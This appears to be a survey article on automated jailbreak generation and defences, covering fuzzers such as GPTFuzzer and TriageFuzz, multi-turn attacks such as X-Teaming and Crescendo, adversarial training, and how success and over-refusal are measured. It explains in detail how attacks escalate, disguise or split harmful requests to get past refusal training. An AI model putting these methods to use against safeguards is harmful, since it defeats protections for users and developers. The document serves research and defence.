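# Automated jailbreak generation and the defences trained against it: fuzzing, latent adversarial training and multi-turn safety alignment

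## Jailbreaks, refusal training and how attacks are scored

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing (pretraining), then fine-tunes it on much smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions but refuses some requests. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. ChatGPT users found many early jailbreaks by hand and shared them on social media. Since 2023, researchers have built programs that find jailbreaks automatically, and others have tried to train models that withstand them.

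### What refusal training does, and why it leaves gaps

Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that deals with harmful requests. In a common form, human raters or another model compare answers to a request for, say, malware, and mark the refusal as better. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make refusals of such requests more likely. This does not reliably remove the underlying knowledge. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe this training as an after-the-fact "repair" of models that can already produce the harmful text.

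Refusal training works well on plain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, the deliberate attack testing that companies do before release. When the prompts were sent undisguised, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of them and Claude to none. The best single attack on each model raised those rates to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude.

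Wei and colleagues offered two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and later papers often repeat them. One is that a model's training objectives can conflict. Training rewards the model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two against the third. In the researchers' "prefix injection" attack, the prompt tells the model to begin its reply with an eager, compliant phrase. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. In ordinary text, a refusal would be very unlikely after such an opening, so the model goes on to answer. With GPT-4, the attack worked on 22% of the 32 prompts, but on only 6% when the researchers replaced the eager phrase with a plain greeting. A related attack, which sets rules against using words common in refusals, worked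 on 25% of the prompts, and on none when the researchers inverted the rules. These differences amount to only five and eight prompts, so the evidence is weak, though both are in the direction the explanation predicts.

The other explanation is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model's abilities do ("mismatched generalization"). Wei and colleagues give the example of Base64, a scheme for writing data as strings of letters and digits. Large models learn Base64 in pretraining, but safety data probably contain few or no encoded requests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the prompts when both request and reply were encoded. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded text, so this gap in safety appeared only when the model became able to read Base64. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data alone will not close such gaps, and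 that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Training a model to resist one type of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed against it. But for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of the 28 attacks in the test succeeded.

Wei and colleagues call their two explanations hypotheses and acknowledge that, with closed models, they could confirm them only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats them as a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. The second explanation is also easy to apply after the fact, since one can say of any successful attack that safety training must have missed it. A fairer test is to predict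 the gap before trying the attack, as *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) does. It combines techniques that a model resists individually, on the hypothesis that safety training did not cover the combination.

### Templates, turns and access

In a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, write an attack as a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ that turns a harmful prompt into a jailbreak prompt:

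$$P_{\text{jailbreak}} = \mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})$$

A jailbreak template is one simple way to build such a transformation. It is a block of text, typically a scenario with instructions, with a slot for the request. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the text in the slot the "question" and the completed template the "jailbreak prompt". An attacker can reuse a good template for many questions. A developer can also train a model against the template's fixed text, but that protection may be shallow. Yu and colleagues show a template that worked on one version of GPT-3.5, failed on the next, and worked again after they added text to the beginning.

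A single-turn attack puts the whole attempt into one message. A multi-turn attack spreads it over a conversation, for instance by opening with harmless questions and building each later request on the model's replies. Some attacks send a model dozens of successive prompts but still count as single-turn, because each prompt starts a fresh conversation.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input would alter the probability of a given output. A second kind of attacker receives numerical scores along with the text, such as the log-probability of each output word. Scores give much less information than gradients, but they show whether a failed attempt came close. The most restricted attacker sees only text, like an ordinary chatbot user. Papers usually call an attacker who sees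 outputs but not weights "black-box", but they differ on whether the term includes attackers who see scores.

An attacker without access to a commercial model's weights can still optimise a jailbreak on an open model and try it on the closed one. Zou and colleagues did this with suffixes, strings of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) appended to harmful requests. They optimised the suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on 388 requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

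### Attack success rate and the judge

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful requests for which somebody or something judges the attack to have succeeded. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for one harmful behaviour $y$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

The attack $g$ produces the test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The term $f_T(x_i)$ is the target model's reply to $x_i$, cut off at $T$ tokens. The judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Papers report the average over behaviours as a single percentage.

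Other papers let the attack try several prompts for each request and count the request as broken if any of them works. On GPT-4, the best single suffix from Zou and colleagues had a success rate of 34.5%, compared with 46.9% for the set. Both ways of counting are valid, but comparing a rate of one kind with a rate of the other is not very informative.

The judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, matters just as much. The crudest judges check replies against a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contains none of about thirty strings typical of refusals, mostly apologies and statements of inability. Other papers fine-tune a classifier, instruct a general model such as GPT-4 to grade the replies, or have people read them. All automatic judges make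 errors. In one comparison of six, the best agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of cases.

Even a perfect judge needs a definition of success. Wei and colleagues accept any on-topic answer, whatever its quality. Mazeika and colleagues require a clear attempt at the harmful task but accept code that does not run, because they want to measure a model's safeguards separately from its competence. Others consider how useful the answer would be to a wrongdoer. The StrongREJECT benchmark, for example, grades how specific the answer is on a continuous scale. The definition can greatly change the measured success rate. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) attacked six recent models over several turns, with one goal in each of seven categories of harm, and scored the same replies twice. The attack succeeded in 97.6% to 100% of cases under a lenient threshold, but in 66.7%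 to 78.6% when a success had to contain complete, real and usable detail. They add that published success rates are not directly comparable across papers, because they rest on different judges, criteria and model versions.

### The benchmarks and attacks that recur

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with their attack, contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. Early jailbreak papers commonly used the instructions, although many can be answered largely with public information. Mazeika and colleagues found that a short Google search could answer half of a sample of 20.

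Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench to standardise scoring, after counting at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. The benchmark fixes the judge, the length of the replies and a set of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of which are text-only. They ran 18 attacks against 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked on all of them. Within a model family, size made no difference to robustness.

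Two further benchmarks measure over-refusal, which is when a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A defence can bring the attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, so that rate means little unless over-refusal is also measured. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones that use similar words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Llama 2, Meta's open chat model of 2023, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright when it ran with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Newer models do well on XSTest. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger, automatically generated test with 80,000 prompts that look risky but are safe, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as a control. Across 32 models,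 the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. Most of the safer models had apparently become safer by becoming less helpful, as one would expect if the two goals compete.

Three attacks recur as points of comparison. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), from Zou and colleagues, is the white-box one. It appends a suffix to the request, 20 tokens long in their main tests, and adjusts the suffix to make the reply likely to begin with an affirmative phrase. At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for every position, tries a random batch of single replacements from the shortlists, and keeps the best. The finished suffix usually reads as gibberish.

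PAIR, introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), needs only text exchanged with the target model. One language model writes a jailbreak prompt for the target, receives the target's reply and the judge's verdict, and revises the prompt. The standard setting allows 90 queries per request, against about 256,000 for GCG. TAP, introduced in *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), adds branching and pruning to PAIR. The attacking model writes several variants each round, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before the target sees them. Removing branching lowered the success rate on GPT-4-Turbo from 84% to 48%, while removing pruning mainly increased the number of queries.

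### Adversarial training and its price

If a program can find the inputs on which a model fails, a developer can train on them. Adversarial training makes a loop of this idea. An inner search looks for the change to the input that does most damage to the model as it currently stands, and an outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. In symbols:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\,x',\,y)\Big]$$

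The model's weights are $\theta$, and $x$ is a request with desired response $y$, here a refusal. $A(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker can use, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model departs from $y$. The formula guarantees protection only within $A(x)$, and only to the extent that the inner search finds the worst case.

For images, the inner search takes fairly little compute, since pixel values vary continuously and a few gradient steps find a damaging change. Text is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be changed in small steps. A gradient can help pick which token to swap, but the search still has to run the model on hundreds of candidates to find which swap helps. According to Mazeika and colleagues, generating one GCG prompt for a model of 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor. At that rate, generating eight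 new prompts for each of 500 training steps would take about 1,300 processor-hours.

Their own method, R2D2, avoids most of this by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts and improving a few of them at each step instead of starting afresh. The training loss pushes the model away from the reply the attacker wants and towards a fixed refusal, while ordinary conversation data keep the model useful. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 at the same size. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, which work very differently from GCG. On a test of general conversation, the model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without the training.

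Zou and colleagues had given a similar warning from computer vision, where they say practitioners almost never use the best defences because these are slow, lower ordinary performance and usually stop only a narrow class of attack. Xu and colleagues also find that studies of jailbreak defences are far fewer and less varied than studies of attacks. Attack papers generally test models whose developers had not prepared for the attack, while defence papers mostly test against attacks that already exist. Surviving those attacks is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a single successful attack is that it is vulnerable. This leaves open how far the reported attacks and defences support each other's claims.

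## Automated search for single prompts: fuzzing experiments

Fuzzing finds faults in software by running a program on many automatically varied inputs. It dates from 1990 and is now a standard way to look for crashes and security holes. A fuzzer starts with a pool of inputs, called seeds. It selects a seed, mutates it (changes it partly at random) and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, or executes code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the mutated input to the pool. It then repeats the process. The tester does not need to know in advance where the faults are.

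Yu and colleagues applied this loop to language models in 2023. Their program, GPTFuzzer, follows the design of AFL, a popular software fuzzer. It varies jailbreak templates and treats a harmful answer as the fault to find.

### How GPTFuzzer works

The seed pool begins with 77 human-written templates collected from the internet. Yu and colleagues kept only templates with a slot that takes any question, and they condensed multi-turn templates into a single message so that each attempt would take one query.

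For each attempt, GPTFuzzer picks a template and has ChatGPT rewrite it, because random changes like the bit flips used in software fuzzing would mostly turn English text into nonsense. There are five kinds of rewriting. "Generate" keeps a template's style but changes the scenario, while "crossover" merges two templates. "Expand" adds text at the beginning, "shorten" condenses the template, and "rephrase" changes the wording but keeps the meaning. ChatGPT's output is partly random, so the same template and instruction can yield many different results.

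GPTFuzzer then puts a harmful question into the slot, sends the finished prompt to the target model and passes the reply to a judge. It adds the new template to the pool if the judge reports a success and discards it otherwise.

Jailbreak fuzzing differs from software fuzzing in the feedback it gets. AFL keeps an input that reaches new code even if nothing crashes, so it can approach a fault gradually. An attacker who sees only text has no equivalent of code coverage, and a refusal reveals little about how close the attempt came. GPTFuzzer gets a graded signal only when it tries each new template on many questions and scores it by the share of questions on which it worked.

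The judge is a small language model, RoBERTa, that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on ChatGPT replies they had labelled by hand. A reply counts as a jailbreak if it contains the forbidden content, even with warnings attached. On questions held out from training, the judge's labels matched the human labels 96% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4. It graded 1,540 replies in 37 seconds, while GPT-4 took almost an hour and a half. A search that needs tens of thousands of verdicts depends on that speed. All the labelled replies were ChatGPT's responses to human-written templates, so the judge may be less accurate on other models and on mutated templates. It also mislabelled 2.7% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, and the chance of at least one such error grows in a search that makes hundreds of attempts and stops at the first apparent success.

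### Choosing the next seed

As the pool grows, the fuzzer needs a rule for picking the next template to mutate. Always taking the best one so far would neglect templates that have had few tries, while picking at random would spend most of the queries on weak ones. A common compromise in software fuzzing is UCB (upper confidence bound), a rule devised for gamblers who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. It gives every seed a score and picks the highest:

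$$\text{score}=\bar{r}+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the seed's average reward so far, $N$ is the number of rounds played, $n$ is the number of times the fuzzer has picked this seed, and $c$ sets the weight given to unexplored seeds. The square root is a bonus that shrinks each time the fuzzer picks the seed.

In an invented example with $N=20$ and $c=0.5$, one seed has an average reward of 0.6 after 10 tries, and a second has an average of 0.4 after one try. The bonus is 0.37 for the first seed and 0.87 for the second, so their scores are 0.97 and 1.27. The fuzzer picks the second seed despite its lower average, because one try is too few to show that it is worse. If its average stays at 0.4, three more tries lower its score to 0.96, and the fuzzer returns to the first seed, whose score is now 0.98.

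Yu and colleagues found that the fuzzer can still get stuck under this rule. If a seed succeeds early, the fuzzer keeps selecting it and templates derived from it, and the pool fills with similar templates. The bonus is probably part of the reason. Every successful mutant enters the pool with no tries, so the formula treats it as unexplored and gives it the largest possible bonus, even though most of these mutants are small variations on templates that are already doing well.

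Their answer, MCTS-Explore, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It arranges the pool as a tree, with the original templates as children of the root and each mutant as a child of the template it came from. To pick a seed, the fuzzer starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with the highest score until it reaches a template without children. The score comes from the formula above, with the parent's visits in place of $N$.

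Two changes keep the search from running down one branch. At each step, there is a fixed probability that the fuzzer stops and uses the template it has reached, so a good parent remains available after it has had offspring. Rewards also shrink with depth. After a success, every template on the path receives

$$\max(\text{reward}-\alpha\cdot\text{path length},\ \beta)$$

where $\alpha$ is a penalty and $\beta$ a small minimum. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a new template works on half the questions, for a reward of 0.5. On a path of length two, the reward counts as 0.3, but on a path of length four it counts as only 0.1. A long lineage has to keep producing much better templates to hold the fuzzer's attention.

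In a test against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the best template found with MCTS-Explore worked on 60% of the questions, compared with 55% for UCB and 37% for random selection. MCTS-Explore beat UCB by only five questions out of 100, and another run of the partly random search might well reverse that result. The advantage of both over random selection is more convincing. Using several kinds of mutation also helped, since no single kind got beyond 47%.

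### What GPTFuzzer found in 2023

Yu and colleagues report success rates of over 90% against both ChatGPT and Llama-2. The ChatGPT figure is weak evidence for fuzzing because the best human-written template had already worked on 99 of the 100 questions, which came from two public datasets. A more informative test started from only the three templates that had failed on every question. GPTFuzzer developed them into a single template that worked on all 100.

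Llama-2-7B-Chat was much harder to break. The best human-written template worked on 20 questions, and none of the 77 templates worked on 46 of the questions. Yu and colleagues allowed up to 500 queries for each of those 46. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 43 of them when it started from the full set of templates, and on all 46, with an average of 22 queries each, when it started from the five best. That average excludes the 7,700 queries used to identify the five best by trying all 77 templates on all 100 questions. Starting from templates that had failed on every question, GPTFuzzer still succeeded on 21.

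GPTFuzzer also searched for templates that would work on many questions at once. With 50,000 queries, it could try about 500 new templates on all 100 questions. The best template worked on 60% of the questions, and for 87% of the questions at least one of the best five worked. When the search started from failed templates, the figures were 53% and 93%. The claim of over 90% success on Llama-2 therefore rests on five attempts per question.

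To see whether templates transfer between models, Yu and colleagues ran the search on ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together, with a limit of 80,000 queries. They then tested the five best templates, unchanged, on models not used in the search, with 100 new questions from the same datasets. At least one of the five worked on 61% of the questions for Google's Bard, 90% for Anthropic's Claude 2, 95% for Google's PaLM 2 and more than 60% for GPT-4.

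Having ChatGPT rewrite the best human-written template five times, without feedback from the target, worked about as well as using the original. Much of GPTFuzzer's success must therefore have come from how it selected templates. On the commercial models, the human-written templates came second to GPTFuzzer's and ahead of GCG's optimised suffixes. This fits the earlier result of Zou and colleagues, whose suffixes rarely worked on Claude 2. The two studies used different requests and judges, but readable scenarios evidently transferred between the models of 2023 better than gibberish did. Developers have since replaced all of those models, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

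### Later fuzzers

GPTFuzzer depends on human-written seeds, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that its templates often share the seeds' phrases and structure. *Papillon* (2024) describes a fuzzer that starts with an empty template pool. It first makes up to ten attempts at each question. In each attempt, GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a template for the question that either gives the target a role to play or places the question in a fictional world. Templates that work enter the pool. The fuzzer then returns to the questions for which no template has worked and uses MCTS-Explore to pick templates from the pool. It can also adapt an existing template to the new question by adding three opening sentences. The design still relies on some human knowledge, because people chose role play and fiction as the themes.

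*Papillon* also uses a stricter judge. A RoBERTa classifier first screens replies for harmful content. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rates how fully each flagged reply answers the question on a scale of 1 to 10, and only a rating of 8 or more counts as a success. Thirty volunteers checked prompts with different ratings and agreed that all 166 of those rated 8 or higher had succeeded. GPT-4 graded the final results, so the search was not optimising against its final grader.

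The attack succeeded on 80% of questions from a subset of AdvBench with GPT-4 and 82% with Google's Gemini-Pro (the abstract gives 74% for Gemini-Pro), using at most 100 queries per question. Under the same limit, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 22% with GPT-4 and 10% with Gemini-Pro. The two performed almost equally on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an easier target, at 90% for the attack and 88% for GPTFuzzer.

The templates in *Papillon* are fluent and usually no longer than 200 tokens, which helps them get past filters that detect strange text. A perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a prompt is under a language model, catches suffixes like GCG's, but in most cases it lowered the *Papillon* attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, reduced the rate on GPT-4 from 80% to 64%. Combining it with SmoothLLM, which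 runs the target on several randomly altered copies of a prompt, reduced it to 52%.

*TurboFuzzLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2025) keeps GPTFuzzer's reusable templates but is designed to waste fewer queries. GPTFuzzer tries every new template on every question, even after a long run of failures. TurboFuzzLLM abandons a template once its consecutive failures reach a tenth of the number of questions. It also learns which mutation suits which original template, and adds five mutations. Two of these, the rules against words common in refusals and the eager opening phrase, come from the hand-written attacks of Wei and colleagues. Another two have a language model imitate the changes that led to the most successful templates so far.

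Goel and colleagues compared the two programs on 200 HarmBench requests with a shared budget of 4,000 queries, an average of 20 per request. TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98% of the requests with GPT-4o and 100% with GPT-4 Turbo, while GPTFuzzer succeeded on 28% and 58%. In a separate test on an older version of GPT-4 Turbo, TurboFuzzLLM reached 97%.

Much of the difference comes from TurboFuzzLLM's better use of its query budget. Its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 31% without the rule for abandoning bad templates, and to 54% without the new mutations. GPTFuzzer's rate rose from 28% to 69% when Goel and colleagues gave it five times as many queries. The 28% therefore mostly reflected how early the search had stopped, and GPT-4o was more vulnerable to GPTFuzzer's method than that figure suggests.

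The templates also worked on new questions. Goel and colleagues tried them without further fuzzing on 100 questions from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, using the same six target models. For 95% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model, at least one template worked, and the best single template worked on 69% to 91%. This transfer between questions is a weaker property than the transfer between models that Yu and colleagues tested, but it means each template can be reused with little extra work.

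Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, reduced the number of queries further. They point out that companies limit how often a customer can query a model and may suspend an account after repeated jailbreak attempts. Their program, TriageFuzz, works on the wording of one request at a time instead of building reusable templates, and it uses an open model as a surrogate for the target. The target returns only text, but the attacker can see the surrogate's internal activations.

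TriageFuzz first finds the attention head in the surrogate that contributes most to its internal representation of prompts it would refuse. An attention head is a component that determines how much each token draws on the others. The weights in this head indicate which words of the request matter most for refusal. Another language model rewrites those words and leaves most of the rest alone, and the attacker sends the new versions to the target. If all of them fail, a simple classifier trained on the surrogate's activations estimates how strongly each version $x_i$ tends towards refusal. Its score $s(x_i)$ determines the share of the next round of rewriting that the version receives:

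$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-s(x_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-s(x_j)/\tau)}$$

The parameter $\tau$ controls how sharply the search favours low scores. For example, if two failed versions score 0.2 and 0.8 and $\tau=0.3$, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so about nine out of ten rewrites would start from the version with the weaker tendency towards refusal. TriageFuzz thus gets a graded signal from a failed attempt, which GPTFuzzer lacks when it works on a single question.

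With 25 queries per request, TriageFuzz succeeded on 94% of HarmBench requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 84% with GPT-4o and 80.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PAIR, the best of the other methods in that test, reached 74%, 61.5% and 28%.

The method assumes that models tend to refuse the same prompts for similar reasons. Chen and colleagues support this with rank correlations of about 0.9 between the refusal scores of different open models. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the prompts included both harmful and harmless ones. If two models agreed only on which group each prompt belonged to, and ranked the prompts within each group at random, the correlation would already be 0.75 for groups of equal size. Better support comes from an experiment in which TriageFuzz rewrote randomly chosen parts of the request, which made success rates rise more slowly on all three models tested.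 Changing the surrogate model made a difference of only a few points.

Researchers have also extended fuzzing from the user's message to the chat template, the fixed formatting that a chat system wraps around messages to mark who is speaking and where a reply should begin. Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, mutate this formatting and use MCTS-Explore to choose among the variants. They report an average success rate of 98.2% on twelve open models, with a loss of 1.1% in ordinary accuracy. This adds little to what an attacker can already do, because anyone who can edit an open model's chat template usually has its weights too and could fine-tune the refusals away. Their result on five commercial models matters more. They could not change these models' formatting, so they imitated altered formatting inside the prompt and succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases.

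### Comparing the cost of a jailbreak

All these papers claim efficiency, but they count queries in different ways.

| Source | Target | What the number counts | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Average per question, with all 46 broken | – | 22.5 |
| *Papillon* | GPT-4 | Average over broken questions only | 19.6 (GPTFuzzer) | 27.2 |
| Goel and colleagues | GPT-4o | All queries divided by requests broken | 73.3 (GPTFuzzer) | 20.3 |
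| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-7B | Limit per request at which 90% are broken | 62 (best baseline) | 18 |

*Papillon* averages query counts over only the questions an attack broke, which favours an attack that solves the easy questions and fails on the rest. By that measure, GPTFuzzer appears to need fewer queries on GPT-4, but it broke only 22% of the questions, compared with 80% for the new method. If every failed question took the full 100 queries, GPTFuzzer used about 374 queries per success and the new method about 52.

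The same attack can also give very different results in different papers. Goel and colleagues measured a 28% success rate for GPTFuzzer on GPT-4o with an average of 20 queries per HarmBench request. Chen and colleagues measured 3% at 20 queries, on the same benchmark and nominally the same model. Goel and colleagues shared their query budget across requests, which probably explains part of the gap, since the search could reuse a good template on other requests and use more queries on the hard ones. The papers also used different judges. A baseline's success rate in someone else's paper is therefore a poor guide to how well the attack can work.

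*Papillon* estimates that running GPTFuzzer on ten questions with GPT-4 costs about $22.55 at a success rate of 30%, or roughly $7.50 per success. These experiments are good evidence that an outsider could find weaknesses in the tested models automatically and for little money.

Fuzzing results are much weaker evidence of how common the weaknesses are. A fuzzer concentrates on prompts that work, so its success rate depends on how long it runs as well as on the model. The rate does not estimate what share of all possible prompts would succeed, or how often ordinary users would receive a harmful answer. It also does not measure how much harm the answers could do. GPTFuzzer's judge accepts partial compliance, and the classifier that Chen and colleagues used looks for violations of a safety policy, but neither checks whether the instructions would work.

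The results are also specific to the model versions tested. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024, and a success against them in a 2026 paper doesn't show that the same prompt works on their successors. But an attacker can run the search again after each update, and a small change may be enough to make an old template work again, as Yu and colleagues found with one template on GPT-3.5.

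### Templates as training data

A developer can run the same search and train a model on the jailbreaks it finds. Goel and colleagues tried this with Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They collected 1,171 prompts that had jailbroken it, 200 from the search on HarmBench and 971 from trying the templates on JailbreakBench. They paired each prompt with a safe answer that Gemma had given to the underlying question, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs.

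Goel and colleagues then tested the defended model with a static attack, which replays old prompts unchanged, and an adaptive attack, which searches for new weaknesses. Later papers often use GPTFuzzer's prompts as a static attack to test a defence. When Goel and colleagues replayed their old templates on the JailbreakBench questions, the share of questions on which at least one template worked fell from 100% to 35%. For the adaptive attack, they ran TurboFuzzLLM again on the HarmBench requests. Its success rate fell from 100% to 26%, and the number of queries per success rose from about 7 to 76.

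The defence clearly made the model harder to attack. But both tests used questions from the training data, so we can't tell whether the model learned to recognise this type of template or to refuse these particular questions. The 35% is also high for a static test, given that the model had trained on every prompt in it that had worked before. The remaining successes must have come either from prompts that training failed to fix or from prompts that had not worked before.

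The 26% also comes from a single budget, since the new search stopped at 4,000 queries. On GPT-4o, GPTFuzzer's success rate had more than doubled with five times as many queries. A longer search might break more of the fine-tuned model's refusals, so 26% is better read as a minimum.

Training against one kind of search may also give little protection against another. R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, resisted that attack well, but TurboFuzzLLM, whose templates are readable text, jailbroke it on 99.5% of the HarmBench requests. Goel and colleagues did not test their fine-tuned Gemma against GCG or PAIR. They also did not test it on harmless requests, so over-refusal may explain part of its improvement.

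## Automated attacks over several turns

The fuzzers described above start a fresh conversation for each attempt, so the target sees every prompt on its own. A multi-turn attack keeps the conversation going. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the target model's reply at turn $t$ as

$$r_t=\mathcal{M}(q_t\mid H_{t-1})$$

where $q_t$ is the attacker's message and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. Because those replies supply context, the harmful request may be only a short follow-up, and no single message has to look harmful.

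Safety training may also prepare models poorly for conversations. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) say in *X-Teaming* that existing safety datasets deal mostly with single exchanges. If so, models that have learned to follow long conversations get little practice at refusing in the middle of one, which is another case of what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization.

### Escalation, role play and splitting

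The best-known method is gradual escalation, in which the attacker starts with a harmless topic and makes each request slightly more specific than the last. To support this, the attacker often role-plays someone, such as a researcher or a novelist, for whom the next question would be normal. Another method is to split the goal into parts that look harmless separately and combine the answers afterwards.

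Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, that these methods differ in how much a defender has to see. Escalation may be obvious in the whole conversation even when no single message reveals it. If the attacker spreads the parts of a goal over separate sessions, each conversation can look innocent, and a defender would have to link the sessions to detect the attack. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss both methods.

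Two attacks from 2024 are the usual points of comparison. Crescendo, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, is the standard form of escalation. It builds on the model's earlier harmless answers, and if the model refuses, it backtracks and tries another message. ActorAttack, by Ren and colleagues, plans further ahead by first mapping a network of "actors" linked in meaning to the harmful goal, each of which offers a different route to it. If the target refuses a message, ActorAttack softens it. On GPT-4o, Rahman and colleagues report success rates of 46% for Crescendo and 84.5% for ActorAttack. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task in a single message, reached 70.5%, so spreading an attack over several turns evidently does not guarantee a higher success rate.

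### X-Teaming

The X-Teaming attack (Rahman et al., 2025) divides the work among four language-model agents. A planner writes a set of attack plans for each harmful request, each with a persona, a context, an overall approach and a route from a neutral topic to the request. The planner receives its earlier plans, which helps it avoid repeating them.

An attacker agent then carries out each plan in conversation with the target. After every reply, a verifier gives a score from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance). If the score holds steady or rises, the attacker moves to the next step of the plan. If it falls, a prompt optimiser rewrites the message using written feedback based on the verifier's scoring. When a plan runs out before the conversation reaches its turn limit, the planner extends it. The attack succeeds as soon as any reply scores 5. X-Teaming uses falling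 scores to detect when a conversation is going wrong, much as TriageFuzz uses its surrogate model to learn from failed prompts.

X-Teaming used ten plans per request, seven turns per conversation and up to four rewrites per turn. It succeeded on 98.1% of HarmBench requests with DeepSeek V3, 94.3% with GPT-4o and 87.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. ActorAttack's rates on those models were 68.6%, 84.5% and 42.1%. For the Claude models, Rahman and colleagues raised X-Teaming's limits to 50 plans, ten turns and five rewrites. It then succeeded on 96.2% of requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 67.9% with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with ActorAttack's 66.5% on the older model.

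The 96.2% is strong evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was vulnerable to a persistent attacker, but weaker evidence of how easily it could be jailbroken. Ten messages in each of 50 conversations would come to 500 messages for a single request, before counting any rewrites. Successful conversations averaged about four turns across the models, but the attacker might have had to abandon many others first.

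In this experiment, GPT-4o wrote the plans, scored the replies during the attack and decided which attacks had succeeded, so the search optimised its attacks using scores from the same model that judged the final results. The separate HarmBench classifier agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts in 84.5% of cases. On models where GPT-4o counted nearly every attack as a success, most of the disagreements were probably attacks that the classifier counted as failures.

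Rahman and colleagues tested how the attacker's budget affects success by attacking a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to resist ActorAttack. With ten plans and no rewriting, raising the limit from two turns to eight increased the success rate from 19.5% to 92.7%. With seven turns, the rate was 70.7% with ten plans and 97.6% with 40. Keeping ten plans but allowing one rewrite raised it from 70.7% to 92.7%. Although the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 41 requests, these differences are too large to be noise. But each change also let the attacker send more messages, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a longer conversation from that of extra tries.

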